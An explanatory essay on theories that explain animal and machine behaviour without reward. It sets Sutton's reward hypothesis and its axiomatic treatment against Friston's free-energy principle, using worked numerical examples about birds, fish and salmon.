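# Explaining behaviour without reward: theories in which organisms minimise surprise, disorder or loss of control

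## Reward, cost and surprise: the concepts needed

Theories of learning and choice usually explain what an agent does by what it stands to gain. Psychologists call this gain reward, economists call it utility, and engineers who build learning machines represent it as a number that the machine is trained to increase. A smaller family of theories holds that organisms act to minimise surprise, disorder or loss of control. These theories explain behaviour without assuming that anything rewards the organism. The best known is active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, which treats perception and action as two ways of avoiding surprise. Others grew out of physiology, control engineering and machine learning.

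### States, rewards and values

*Reinforcement learning* is the study of how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to maximise a numerical reward. For example, the agent might be a bird that feeds in two places, a hedge and a field. Its *state* is the place where it sits. In either state it has two *actions*, staying and flying to the other place. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reward* is a single number that the agent receives at each step, here the number of berries it eats. A step at the hedge yields ten berries nine times in ten and otherwise none, an average of 9. A step in the field yields thirty berries half the time and otherwise none, an average of 15. Flying takes one step, during which the bird does not eat.

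The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite and gives more weight to rewards in the near future (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy.

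Suppose the bird sits in the hedge and γ is 0.9. If it always stays, the value of the hedge is 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. If it flies at once and then remains in the field, it gets nothing on the first step, but the value is 0.9 × 15/(1 − 0.9) = 135, so flying is better. With γ at 0.5, staying is worth 18 and flying 15, so the bird should stay. A discount factor of 0.5 is equivalent to assuming an even chance, at every step, that the current step is the last, so a bird with many hawks nearby has reason to take the berries in front of it.

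Many researchers regard this scheme as a general account of purpose, based on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis that all goals can be well understood as maximising the expected sum of rewards.

### Cost is reward with the sign changed

Control engineers describe the same kind of problem with *costs*, which the agent minimises. If every reward r becomes a cost c = −r, the bird's two policies have expected total costs of −90 and −135, and the policy with the lower cost is still the flight to the field. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, write out both versions of the equation that defines the best attainable value of a state. In simplified notation they are:

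V(s) = max over actions of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

J(s) = min over actions of [ c(s, a) + γ × expected J(next state) ]

If we replace c with −r, J becomes −V and the best action in every state stays the same. So a biologist who says the bird minimises a shortage of berries need not disagree with one who says it maximises berries.

The theories disagree about where the number for reward or cost comes from. In the usual formulation of reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward together with the next state. "Environment" here includes anything the agent cannot alter at will, so it includes the computation of reward, even though an animal's own brain presumably does that computation. In the rival theories, the number comes from the agent's own expectations, and the cost is high when the agent observes something that its model of the world made improbable. Sajid,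 Ball and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Active inference* that how rewarding an outcome is depends on the creature and not on its environment. It may differ between two animals in the same place, or for the same animal at different times.

### Surprise, entropy and the model behind them

The *surprise* of an observation o is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprise(o) = −ln P(o)

The term refers to this number and not to a feeling. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

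The probability comes from a *generative model*, which is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what it senses. It has two parts: the probability P(s) of each hidden state, and the probability P(o|s) of an observation given that state. Suppose that the hedge is either ripe or half stripped, and that the bird cannot see which until it searches. Its model gives "ripe" a probability of 0.8, with berries certain in a ripe hedge and an even chance of berries in a stripped one. Adding up over the hidden states gives

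P(berries) = 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9

Finding berries then has a surprise of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats, and finding none has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats, about 22 times as much. Summing over two hidden states is easy, but an animal in a real landscape faces far too many possible hidden states to sum over. Active inference therefore uses free energy, a computable quantity that is never smaller than surprise.

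*Entropy* is average surprise, each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

H = −Σ P(o) ln P(o)

For the hedge this is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. For the field, where berries and no berries are equally likely, it is 0.693 nats, the highest possible figure for two outcomes. The bird with γ at 0.9 flies to the field because the field has more food. A bird whose only cost was the entropy of its meals would stay in the hedge, because the hedge is more regular. (It would do better still by flying back and forth for ever, certain of finding nothing, and this is the germ of the best-known objection to such theories.)

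The fourth quantity compares two probability distributions. The *KL divergence* of q from p, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(o) ln [ q(o)/p(o) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For example, a newly arrived bird might assign a probability of 0.5 to finding berries in a hedge. If the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the truth from its forecast is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. The order matters, because swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats. The bird's average surprise is 0.693 nats, which is the hedge's entropy of 0.325 plus the divergence of 0.368. Learning can remove only the divergence, so a bird that wants average surprise below 0.325 nats has to change the hedge or go somewhere else.

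Renaming a reward as a negative cost changes nothing, but rewarding an agent for surprise produces the opposite behaviour to penalising it for surprise, and both designs exist. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a reward equal to the surprise of each observation, so its expected value is the entropy of the agent's forecast. An agent with this reward prefers to keep a random display running even when it has nothing to learn from it. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) proposes a compromise between the two designs, in which the agent is rewarded only for the part of expected surprise that learning could remove. In the bird's case, that part is the newcomer's error about the hedge, not the hedge's own irregularity.

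### What "without reward" can mean

A theorist who claims to explain behaviour without reward may be making a weak claim, a moderate one or a radical one.

The weak claim is that no reward signal arrives from outside. Plenty of ordinary reinforcement learning fits this description. Murphy's discussion of "reward-free RL" includes intrinsic rewards, such as a bonus for trying an action that the agent has seldom tried in its present state. Yet such an agent still maximises a sum of rewards, which it computes itself.

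The moderate claim is that the theory does not need reward as a basic concept. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) took a standard test problem in which a simulated car has to climb a hill too steep for its engine. They solved it by specifying a probability distribution over the states the car should occupy, and concluded that they had no need of "the notion of reward, value or utility". *What is value* (2012) extends the approach to costs, replacing them with prior beliefs about what will happen. Such a theory can still include rewards such as food. Sajid and colleagues treat a reward as an observation like any other, which the agent may or may not prefer.

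The radical claim is that the agent does not optimise any single number. A bird would fit this claim if it ran on a few separate habits (leave when a shadow passes, drink when thirsty, otherwise peck) with no common scale for weighing them. Active inference does not describe such a bird, because its agents rank plans by expected free energy, a score that combines distance from preferred outcomes with remaining uncertainty. Sweeney and colleagues call this score "a single scalar objective".

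Most theories built on surprise, order or control make the moderate claim, and the term "reward-free" is best kept for it. This claim is often confused with the weak one, partly because anyone can relabel a low cost as a high reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) relabels Friston's theory this way, describing it as an account of internal reward in which an agent receives more reward the better it minimises surprise. That description is compatible with the absence of an external reward signal, but it conflicts with the claim that the theory can do without the concept of reward, so the relabelling needs a separate argument.

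### Predictability, order and control

Between them, the rival cost functions measure three properties of an agent's world that everyday language does not distinguish.

*Predictability* means that the agent can forecast its next observation from earlier ones. Its measure is the entropy that remains in the next observation once the past is known, and low is predictable. *Order* means that the agent visits few states, so that the distribution of its states over a long period has low entropy. *Controllability* means that actions determine outcomes. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, a study of children, adolescents and adults, describes how to estimate it: forecast the next state from the present state alone, forecast it again from the state and the action together, and see how much the second forecast improves on the first. As a formula,

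control = H(next state | state) − H(next state | state, action)

A related quantity, empowerment, is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its own future observations.

Predictability, confinement to a few states, and control can each occur without the other two. A passenger who cannot leave a train on a loop of 100 stations always knows which station comes next, but passes through all of them and has no influence over the route. An animal that never leaves its burrow stays in one state, but hears eight kinds of noise from above in a random order that it can neither predict nor control. When a television viewer presses the buttons of a 100-channel remote control at random, each press fully determines the channel, but the viewer eventually sees every channel and nobody could predict the next one from the previous ones.

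| Case | Uncertainty about the next observation, given past ones | Entropy of the states visited | Improvement from knowing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train passenger | 0 | 4.605 | 0 |
| Animal in its burrow | 2.079 | 0 | 0 |
| Viewer with remote control | 4.605 | 4.605 | 4.605 |

All figures are in nats. Low numbers mean predictability in the first column and order in the second, and high numbers mean control in the third.

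Order and predictability are not fully independent. When observations fully reveal the state, the uncertainty in the next observation cannot exceed the entropy of the states visited, so a strictly orderly world is also predictable. The burrow can be orderly but unpredictable only because the noises carry no information about where the animal is. A predictable world need not be orderly, as the train example shows.

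Control tends to make outcomes more predictable, though not always, because a viewer who has already chosen a button can forecast the channel perfectly. *Infants and Mobiles*, a modelling study of how infants discover that their movements affect a toy, considers an action that switches the toy from regular to random motion. This action clearly affects the toy, but makes its motion less certain. The study criticises widely used models of controllability for tending to infer influence only where actions make outcomes more certain.

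Two situations can also have equal odds but differ in how much control the animal has. In a simulation in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, a shock follows a red cue 80% of the time whatever the animal does. After a black cue, the shock follows 80% of the time if the animal pulls a chain and every time if it doesn't. An animal that always pulls the chain faces the same odds under both cues, with the same entropy of 0.500 nats. In the model, goal-directed choice grew stronger and reflex-like responses grew weaker only under the black cue, where the animal's action affects the outcome.

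Experimenters have also separated control from prediction in live subjects. *The Influence of Predictability and Controllability on Stress Responses* recounts a classic study by Weiss in which rats that could do nothing about electric shocks developed raised stress hormones and stomach lesions. Rats that could prevent a shock by turning a wheel showed no more stress than rats that received no shocks. Roughly the same was true of rats that could not prevent the shocks but saw a warning light before each one. The usual explanation is that these rats knew they were safe when the light was off.

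Habermann and Büchel (2025), in *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations*, tested whether control has an effect beyond that of prediction. Volunteers either chose the intensity of a painful heat stimulus, learned in advance which intensity the computer had chosen, or received the stimulus without notice. Among the 59 people in the brain-scanning sample, repeated ratings of the same stimulus on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 14.3 points without notice, 10.8 with notice and 9.7 with choice. Most of the reduction came from prediction. The further reduction from control was small, its 95% interval barely excluded zero, and it was smaller still in an earlier sample of 54. Habermann and Büchel attribute it to more precise expectations, with no separate mechanism for control. If they are right, control and prediction are defined differently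 but affect the perception of pain through the same mechanism.

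## The case for reward: what the reward hypothesis says and when it holds

It is easy to describe a hungry bird as maximising a reward, because berries can be counted. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that every goal can be described this way. His reward hypothesis says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which he calls reward. A scalar is a single number, and the expected value of the summed rewards is called the expected return.

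The phrase "can be well thought of as" makes the reward hypothesis a claim about how goals can be described. Sutton holds that, for any goal a creature has, there is some reward whose maximisation amounts to achieving it. The creature need not calculate that reward, and its brain need not contain a signal that carries it. Evidence that dopamine carries such a signal would support a theory of how brains learn, but it would not settle the hypothesis. Reward also does not mean pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, which reports a discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, Taha gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for the sake of a later achievement.

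The numbers have no fixed meaning on their own either. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation whose meaning is a ranking of ways to behave. If every berry counted as two units instead of one, the bird would make all the same choices, so the two reward functions express the same goal. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on which rankings a sum of rewards can reproduce.

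### The stronger claim that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) go further and propose that perception, memory, language and the other abilities that make up intelligence arise because an agent needs them to maximise reward in a complicated world. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals. The choice of reward may matter little. An agent that gained one point for each round pebble it collected would have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and perhaps set up a company to collect pebbles. They also conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error in such a world would become generally intelligent, though they don't guarantee how quickly.

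Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Collecting pebbles might require intelligence even if some goals had no matching reward, and agents might fail to learn the abilities they needed even if every goal had one.

The best evidence that reward is enough comes from machines. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, received a reward of 0 until the end of each game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine the results, but AlphaZero learned them all together. *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025) adds AlphaProof, the first AI to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* cites DeepSeek-R1, which acquired complex reasoning skills from a simple reward signal.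 DeepSeek-R1 began as a language model trained on human text, so it shows that reward can build reasoning on top of existing knowledge. AlphaZero started without human games, but Go has a single, undisputed goal.

Sutton and Silver have since extended the argument, proposing that the next AI agents should learn from their own experience, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. *Experience Is More Than Reward* describes one part of the plan, a two-level scheme in which human goals sit above a reward function that selects and combines signals measured in the world. It also criticises Silver and Sutton for leaving this process unexplained. This is a fair criticism of a plan for building agents, but it does not count against the reward hypothesis, since a suitable reward may exist even if nobody knows how to find it.

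Part of the reward-is-enough claim may be true by definition, though evidence can test whether particular abilities appear. In an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton said that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". He added that reward is enough to specify the problem, but that the solution may need much else, including a model of the world.

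Silver and colleagues also considered minimising surprise as an alternative principle. They accept that it may produce several natural abilities, but doubt that anyone could direct it at a wide range of goals, such as courting a mate or checkmating an opponent. Friston's group would dispute this, because they got their simulated car up its hill by specifying which states it should expect to occupy. In the interview, Sutton drew a related contrast with homeostasis, the regulation of a quantity such as temperature. He said a regulator drives errors to zero and follows instructions, whereas a reward maximiser has to discover what to do. An error with its sign changed is mathematically a reward, so the contrast is about how much the agent must find out for itself.

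### Goals as preferences over histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They define a *history* as a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, an agent that picks a policy is picking a *lottery*, a set of possible histories with a probability for each. A goal is a preference relation over lotteries, meaning that it specifies which of any two is at least as good. The environment limits which lotteries the agent can bring about but isn't part of the goal. One policy is better than another if its lotteries are always preferred from some length of history onwards, so a temporary setback doesn't count against a good policy.

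On this reading, the hypothesis is true if every such preference relation has a reward under which the preferred policies are the ones with higher returns. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor differ from step to step and list five axioms, four of which come from the expected utility theory of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that an agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate also prefers apples to chocolate, which rules out cycles.

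*Independence* concerns mixtures, in which chance decides the outcome. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same chance of heads. Both coins yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields the apple and the other the banana. Independence requires this person to prefer the apple coin, however small the chance of heads. The argument for this is that tails gives the same result either way, and heads brings back the original choice.

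Many people nevertheless break the axiom. Offered 30 pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 40 pounds, they take the 30. Offered a 25% chance of 30 or a 20% chance of 40, they take the chance of 40. Yet the second pair is just the first pair behind a coin that cancels the whole offer three times in four. Let u stand for the value of each prize, with nothing worth 0. The first choice implies u(30) > 0.8 × u(40), and dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40), which contradicts the second choice. No assignment of values to the prizes can fit both. The pattern is a version of a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. People who choose this way attach extra importance to certainty, which is a property of the whole lottery and not of any prize in it. (Entropy is also a property of the whole lottery, so it is a real question whether surprise minimisers obey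 independence.)

*Continuity* requires that if a bird prefers thirty berries to ten and ten berries to death, some gamble between thirty berries and death is exactly as good to it as ten berries for certain. The axiom rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, examine an agent for which any chance of disaster, however small, is worse than every safe outcome. A bird like this takes the gamble if there is no risk of death and refuses it if there is any, so no gamble is exactly as good to it as ten certain berries. A theorem of Hausner's from 1954 covers agents that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity. Describing their goals requires a list of numbers in order of priority. For the bird, safety comes first, and food matters only when choosing between equally safe options.

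The last axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*, is about time. Write t·A for the history A with an extra step t placed before it, and u for the utility of a history. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier event may shrink the difference between two later courses of events, but it may not reverse their order. This rules out some preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms. Suppose a cautious bird values a history at the square root of the number of berries in it. It can take 5 berries for certain or an even chance of 11 or none. If it has eaten nothing so far, it compares √5 = 2.24 with half of √11, or 1.66, and takes the 5. After a feast of 100 berries, it compares √105 = 10.247 with the average of √111 and √100, which is 10.268, and gambles. The bird satisfies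 the classical axioms because it always maximises an expected utility, but the earlier meal has reversed its preference.

### What the theorem delivers

From these axioms a reward follows in a few lines. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and define the reward of a step as the utility of that step alone, r(t) = u(t). Putting the empty history in place of B in the equation above gives

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

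The utility of a history is the reward of its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this rule at every step gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ and so on, which is the return. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that anything which maximises such a sum obeys all five axioms. The preferences determine the discount factors exactly and the rewards up to a change of unit.

The theorem concerns *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step. If a reward may depend on the entire past, the four classical axioms are enough, because each step's reward can be the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. For the cautious bird, 5 berries would give a reward of 2.24 on an empty stomach and 0.247 after the feast. The bird would have to remember a running total, and in general an agent would need a complete record of its life, which no real agent has.

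### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories.

Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. Suppose the bird flies back and forth between hedge and field, and at each stop either sings or keeps quiet. Its task is to sing at exactly one of the two places, no matter which.

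| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sing at the hedge only | Yes | h(sing) + f(quiet) |
| Sing in the field only | Yes | h(quiet) + f(sing) |
| Sing at both | No | h(sing) + f(sing) |
| Keep quiet at both | No | h(quiet) + f(quiet) |

Here h and f are the rewards at the hedge and in the field. The two acceptable policies together earn h(sing) + h(quiet) + f(sing) + f(quiet), and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot each earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting changes the weight of each place, but the argument still holds.

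Tasks that no reward can express are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, and used an algorithm to check whether a reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Bowling and colleagues say the example violates the axiom about time, because whether singing in the field is good depends on what the bird did at the hedge. If the state includes the bird's last action, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite of last time expresses the task. The result therefore limits what a reward can express under a given description of the world, and Sutton's hypothesis does not require a particular description. However, rewards that depend on long histories are hard to learn from.

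How severe the limits are also depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if a task is one fixed policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because real learners seldom find the best policy and have to choose among inferior ones. By this standard, Markov rewards cannot express most risk-averse goals or most goals that depend on what the agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the start.

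### Several goals at once

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues that animals have many goals, which one number cannot represent. Evolution may select for reproductive success alone, but the animals it produces seek food, water, sex and company. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Even an appetite for salt depends on taste, signals connected with ingestion and detectors of concentration in the blood. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce learning and imitation, but doubt that it could produce the full range of human social behaviour and language, which involve conflicting aims.

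Even if the body uses separate signals, a single number could still describe what they jointly achieve. Skalse and Abate raise a stronger, mathematical objection. They prove that a goal built from several rewards reduces to one Markov reward only if it is a weighted sum of them. Suppose an animal can collect 10 units of food, 10 of water or 5 of each, and it ranks policies by the need that is worse served. It prefers the balanced policy, which scores 5 where the others score 0. But any weighted sum gives the balanced policy the average of the other two policies' scores, so it can never beat both.

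A defender of reward can ask what "worse served" means here. If the animal tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to seek food or water that day, it would live well, and a reward that depended on its current stores of both could describe its goal. If it tossed one coin at birth and sought only food or only water for life, its intake, averaged over the two outcomes, would still be 5 of each, but it would be certain to die of hunger or thirst. Both plans satisfy a goal defined only by averages. Such a goal also violates independence, because it makes a toss-up between two equally bad lives better than either of them. On this view, the goal that no reward can express is a poor account of what the animal needs, and a reward can express the sensible one.

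Bowling and colleagues find a similar fault in goals that set a limit on an average. Suppose a bird wants as many berries as possible, provided that its chance of meeting a hawk stays at or below 10%. It prefers a safe hedge with 5 berries to a field with 20 berries and a 20% risk. But if a coin flip decides whether it stays in the nest, the plan to visit the field carries only a 10% risk, which is within the limit, and yields an average of 10 berries against 2.5 for the hedge. The bird now prefers the field, and this reversal violates independence.

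Vamplew and colleagues make another argument, which this reply does not answer. An agent that learns about food and water separately can adapt at once when its priorities change, whereas one that has seen only their sum has to learn again. This is a reason to build or evolve agents with several reward signals, even if one number could describe their goal.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object mainly to completeness. Some goods may be incomparable, as people have thought happiness and justice to be, and some may be incommensurable, with no common measure for, say, a walk on the beach and breakfast. This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast should choose the walk if it becomes slightly better, while someone who cannot compare them may still have no preference. The fact that people choose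 between such things doesn't show that they rank them, since people can choose without a ranking. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask researchers to be aware of what a scalar reward leaves out and to consider other ways of describing goals, not to give up reward.

The defence against the Allais pattern is that people can have rational goals and pursue them badly. Bowling and colleagues separate the expression of a goal from the behaviour that follows. This distinction protects the hypothesis from most experiments on human choice, but also makes it less informative about what people will do. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), a commentary on *Three Dogmas*, accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed process from the one the hypothesis was meant to capture.

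### What a rival theory must show

Explaining behaviour through surprise, order or control, without mentioning reward, does not refute the reward hypothesis. Sutton claims only that goals can be described in terms of reward, and someone may be able to supply such a description afterwards. Refuting the hypothesis requires a goal that no reward can describe. If a goal violates only the axiom about time, adding memory removes the violation, so the goal must violate completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity. The theorist must also show that the preference behind the violation is part of the goal itself, not a mistake in pursuing it.

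The other route is to deny that goals are preferences over histories. Surprise minimisers may not have such goals, because how bad an outcome is for them depends on how probable they thought it was, as well as on what happened.

Explaining behaviour without reward is easier than refuting the reward hypothesis, and can still be worthwhile. For any fixed policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal, so finding a reward that fits what an animal has already done explains very little. A rival theory has the advantage if it can predict what the animal will do in a new situation from quantities measured beforehand, such as how predictable or controllable the situation is.

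## From staying alive to minimising surprise: the free-energy argument

Friston's theory starts from what an organism needs in order to exist, not from what it wants. A fish can live at many depths and temperatures but dies on land. Every organism has a range of conditions like this, and Friston argues that staying within it means keeping surprise low. His conclusion is the *free energy principle*, that anything which persists must minimise its free energy. The argument has six steps:

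1. An organism that persists stays within a limited range of states.
2. The distribution of its states therefore has low entropy.
3. Over a long time, entropy equals average surprise.
4. The organism must therefore avoid surprising observations.
5. It cannot calculate surprise, but it can calculate free energy, which is never smaller than surprise.
6. It must therefore minimise free energy.

None of the six steps involves reward. If all six are sound, any animal that seeks food or comfort and survives is minimising free energy, and reward is at most another way of describing its behaviour.

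### From a limited range of states to low entropy

Friston and colleagues set out the argument formally in the paper that contains the simulated car. An organism can keep its traits only within a small region of all the states it could be in. A fish out of water, for example, soon loses them. Random forces constantly push the organism towards the edge of this region, so it has to act against them to survive.

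This confinement keeps entropy low. A fish that spends 999 of every 1,000 moments in water and the other on land has an entropy of 0.0079 nats over these two states. A fish that divided its time equally between them would have an entropy of 0.693 nats and would soon die.

This puts an upper limit on entropy but does not show that entropy must be as low as possible. A fish that explores a whole lake has higher entropy over locations than one that hides under a stone, yet it may be no closer to death. Staying alive requires the organism to stay within bounds, which is a weaker condition than minimising anything.

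The argument also has to connect states to observations, because an organism can only respond to what it senses. A fish with no working senses would have perfectly regular sensations wherever it was, even on land. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that regular sensations are not enough, and assume that natural selection has given organisms senses that register their states well, so that keeping sensations regular also keeps those states within bounds.

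### Averages over a life that ends

For the first fish, the surprise of being in the water is 0.001 nats and the surprise of being on land is 6.908 nats. The average over 1,000 moments is 0.0079 nats, which equals the entropy because the probabilities are the fractions of time this fish spends in each state. But Friston and colleagues define the distribution for a large collection of organisms at equilibrium with their surroundings. To apply it to a single life, they assume *ergodicity*, which means that the share of time one organism spends in a state equals the share of the population in that state at any moment.

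Creatures that grow and die can violate this assumption. Suppose 100 salmon hatch in a river each year and spend one year there, and the 10 that survive spend three years at sea before they return to spawn and die. At any moment there are 100 salmon in the river and 30 at sea, so a salmon picked at random has a 23% chance of being at sea. But a salmon that survives spends 75% of its life there. The surprise of being at sea is 1.47 nats using the first figure and 0.29 using the second, and only the second describes a successful salmon. Averaging over an infinite future doesn't help either, because every salmon is dead for nearly all of it, which would make death its least surprising state.

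Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, find a related problem in the attempt to base the free energy principle on physics. Friston and others have described it as a version of Hamilton's principle, the law that a mechanical system follows the path for which a quantity called action is stationary, usually at a minimum. Hamilton's principle applies to systems that conserve energy and whose motion could also run backwards. Organisms lose energy to their surroundings and develop in only one direction, so the free energy principle cannot both apply to them and be equivalent to Hamilton's principle. Radomski and Dołęga conclude that the two principles are only analogous, so the status of Hamilton's principle as a law of physics does not carry over to the free energy principle.

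One defence is to apply the argument only over hours or days, when an adult animal's body changes so little that long-run averages are a fair approximation. The argument can then still cover how a bird keeps its temperature steady, but not how it develops from an egg.

### Free energy as a bound on surprise

Calculating surprise requires a sum over hidden states that is too large for an organism to carry out, so free energy uses the organism's current belief instead. Let q(s) be the probability that the organism now gives to each hidden state s. The free energy of an observation o is

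F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / P(o, s) ]

where P(o, s) is the probability that its generative model gives to the observation and the hidden state together. This formula also contains a sum over hidden states, but the organism can use a simple form of q that makes the sum easy. Friston and colleagues use a bell curve, which needs only a mean and a spread.

The joint probability P(o, s) equals P(s|o) × P(o). Substituting this into the formula gives

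F = −ln P(o) + D( q(s) ‖ P(s|o) )

The first term is the surprise. The second is the KL divergence of the organism's belief from the *posterior*, the belief that Bayes' rule for revising probabilities gives after the observation. A KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. The two are equal when the organism's belief is the posterior.

The joint probability also equals P(o|s) × P(s), and this gives

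F = D( q(s) ‖ P(s) ) − Σ q(s) ln P(o|s)

The first term is the *complexity* of the belief, which measures how far it has moved from what the organism believed before the observation. The sum after the minus sign is the belief's *accuracy*, which is high when the hidden states the organism considers probable make the observation likely. An organism with low free energy explains what it senses while changing its belief as little as possible.

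Suppose a bird hears a rustle that could come from a cat or the wind, which it considered equally likely beforehand. A cat would make this sound with a probability of 0.8 and the wind with a probability of 0.2. The probability of the rustle is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. By Bayes' rule, the bird should now give the cat a probability of 0.8.

| Belief after the rustle | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
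|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 50%, wind 50% | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| Cat 80%, wind 20% | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| Cat 100% | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

The undecided bird keeps its earlier belief, so its complexity is zero, but that belief explains the rustle poorly. The bird that is certain of a cat has the most accurate belief, but it has moved too far from its earlier one. Both have a free energy 0.223 nats above the surprise. Only the bird with the correct posterior brings free energy down to the surprise, 0.693 nats.

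### What perception and action can each change

Once the bird has heard the rustle, the surprise stays at 0.693 nats no matter what it then believes, so perception can lower free energy only by bringing the belief closer to the posterior, which tightens the bound.

Action can lower surprise itself, because it changes what the organism observes next. When a bird finds no berries in a hedge where it expected them, changing its beliefs cannot bring its free energy below the surprise of that observation. If it flies to another hedge where it expects berries and finds them, the new observation is much less surprising.

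Friston and colleagues demonstrated the effect of action with a simulated agent that expected to move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping, chaotic path. Nothing in its surroundings produced this movement, and without action the agent would have come to rest. Because rest contradicted its predictions, the agent moved itself along the path, and it stayed there when the experimenters applied an outside force. When they switched off its ability to act, the same force pushed it about at random. A modeller can give the agent other goals by changing what it expects.

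Lowering free energy reliably lowers surprise only if the organism keeps its beliefs close to the posterior throughout. Friston and colleagues state that an agent which minimises free energy implicitly minimises surprise, because free energy is an upper bound on surprise, but this does not follow in every case. Suppose the undecided bird, with a free energy of 0.916, next hears a sound whose surprise is 0.8 nats and forms exactly the right belief about it. Its free energy falls to 0.8 while its surprise rises from 0.693 to 0.8.

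### Deriving beliefs from physics

The argument so far assumes that the organism has a model and beliefs. In papers from 2012 onwards, Friston tried to derive both from physics by proving that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings will appear to hold beliefs about them.

The proof relies on a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that statistically separates an inside from an outside. If the state of the blanket is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not affect directly, and active states, which the outside does not affect directly.

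Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, illustrate this with a mercury thermometer. The room's temperature is outside the blanket, the height of the column is inside it, and the blanket itself consists of the mercury's temperature (sensory) and volume (active). We can describe the mercury as expanding with heat, but because each expected height corresponds to a range of likely room temperatures, we can also describe the column as inferring the room's temperature. The principle extends this second description to anything that has a Markov blanket and has settled into a steady state.

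Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, divided Friston's 2013 version of this proof into six steps and found that three do not hold. They first noted that the literature contained two definitions of a Markov blanket. One requires that the inside and the outside never act on each other directly, and the other that they be statistically independent once the state of the blanket is known. They constructed systems of four variables to show that neither definition implies the other. The two can differ because effects that travel around the loop of sensing and acting create correlations between inside and outside over time, even without direct contact.

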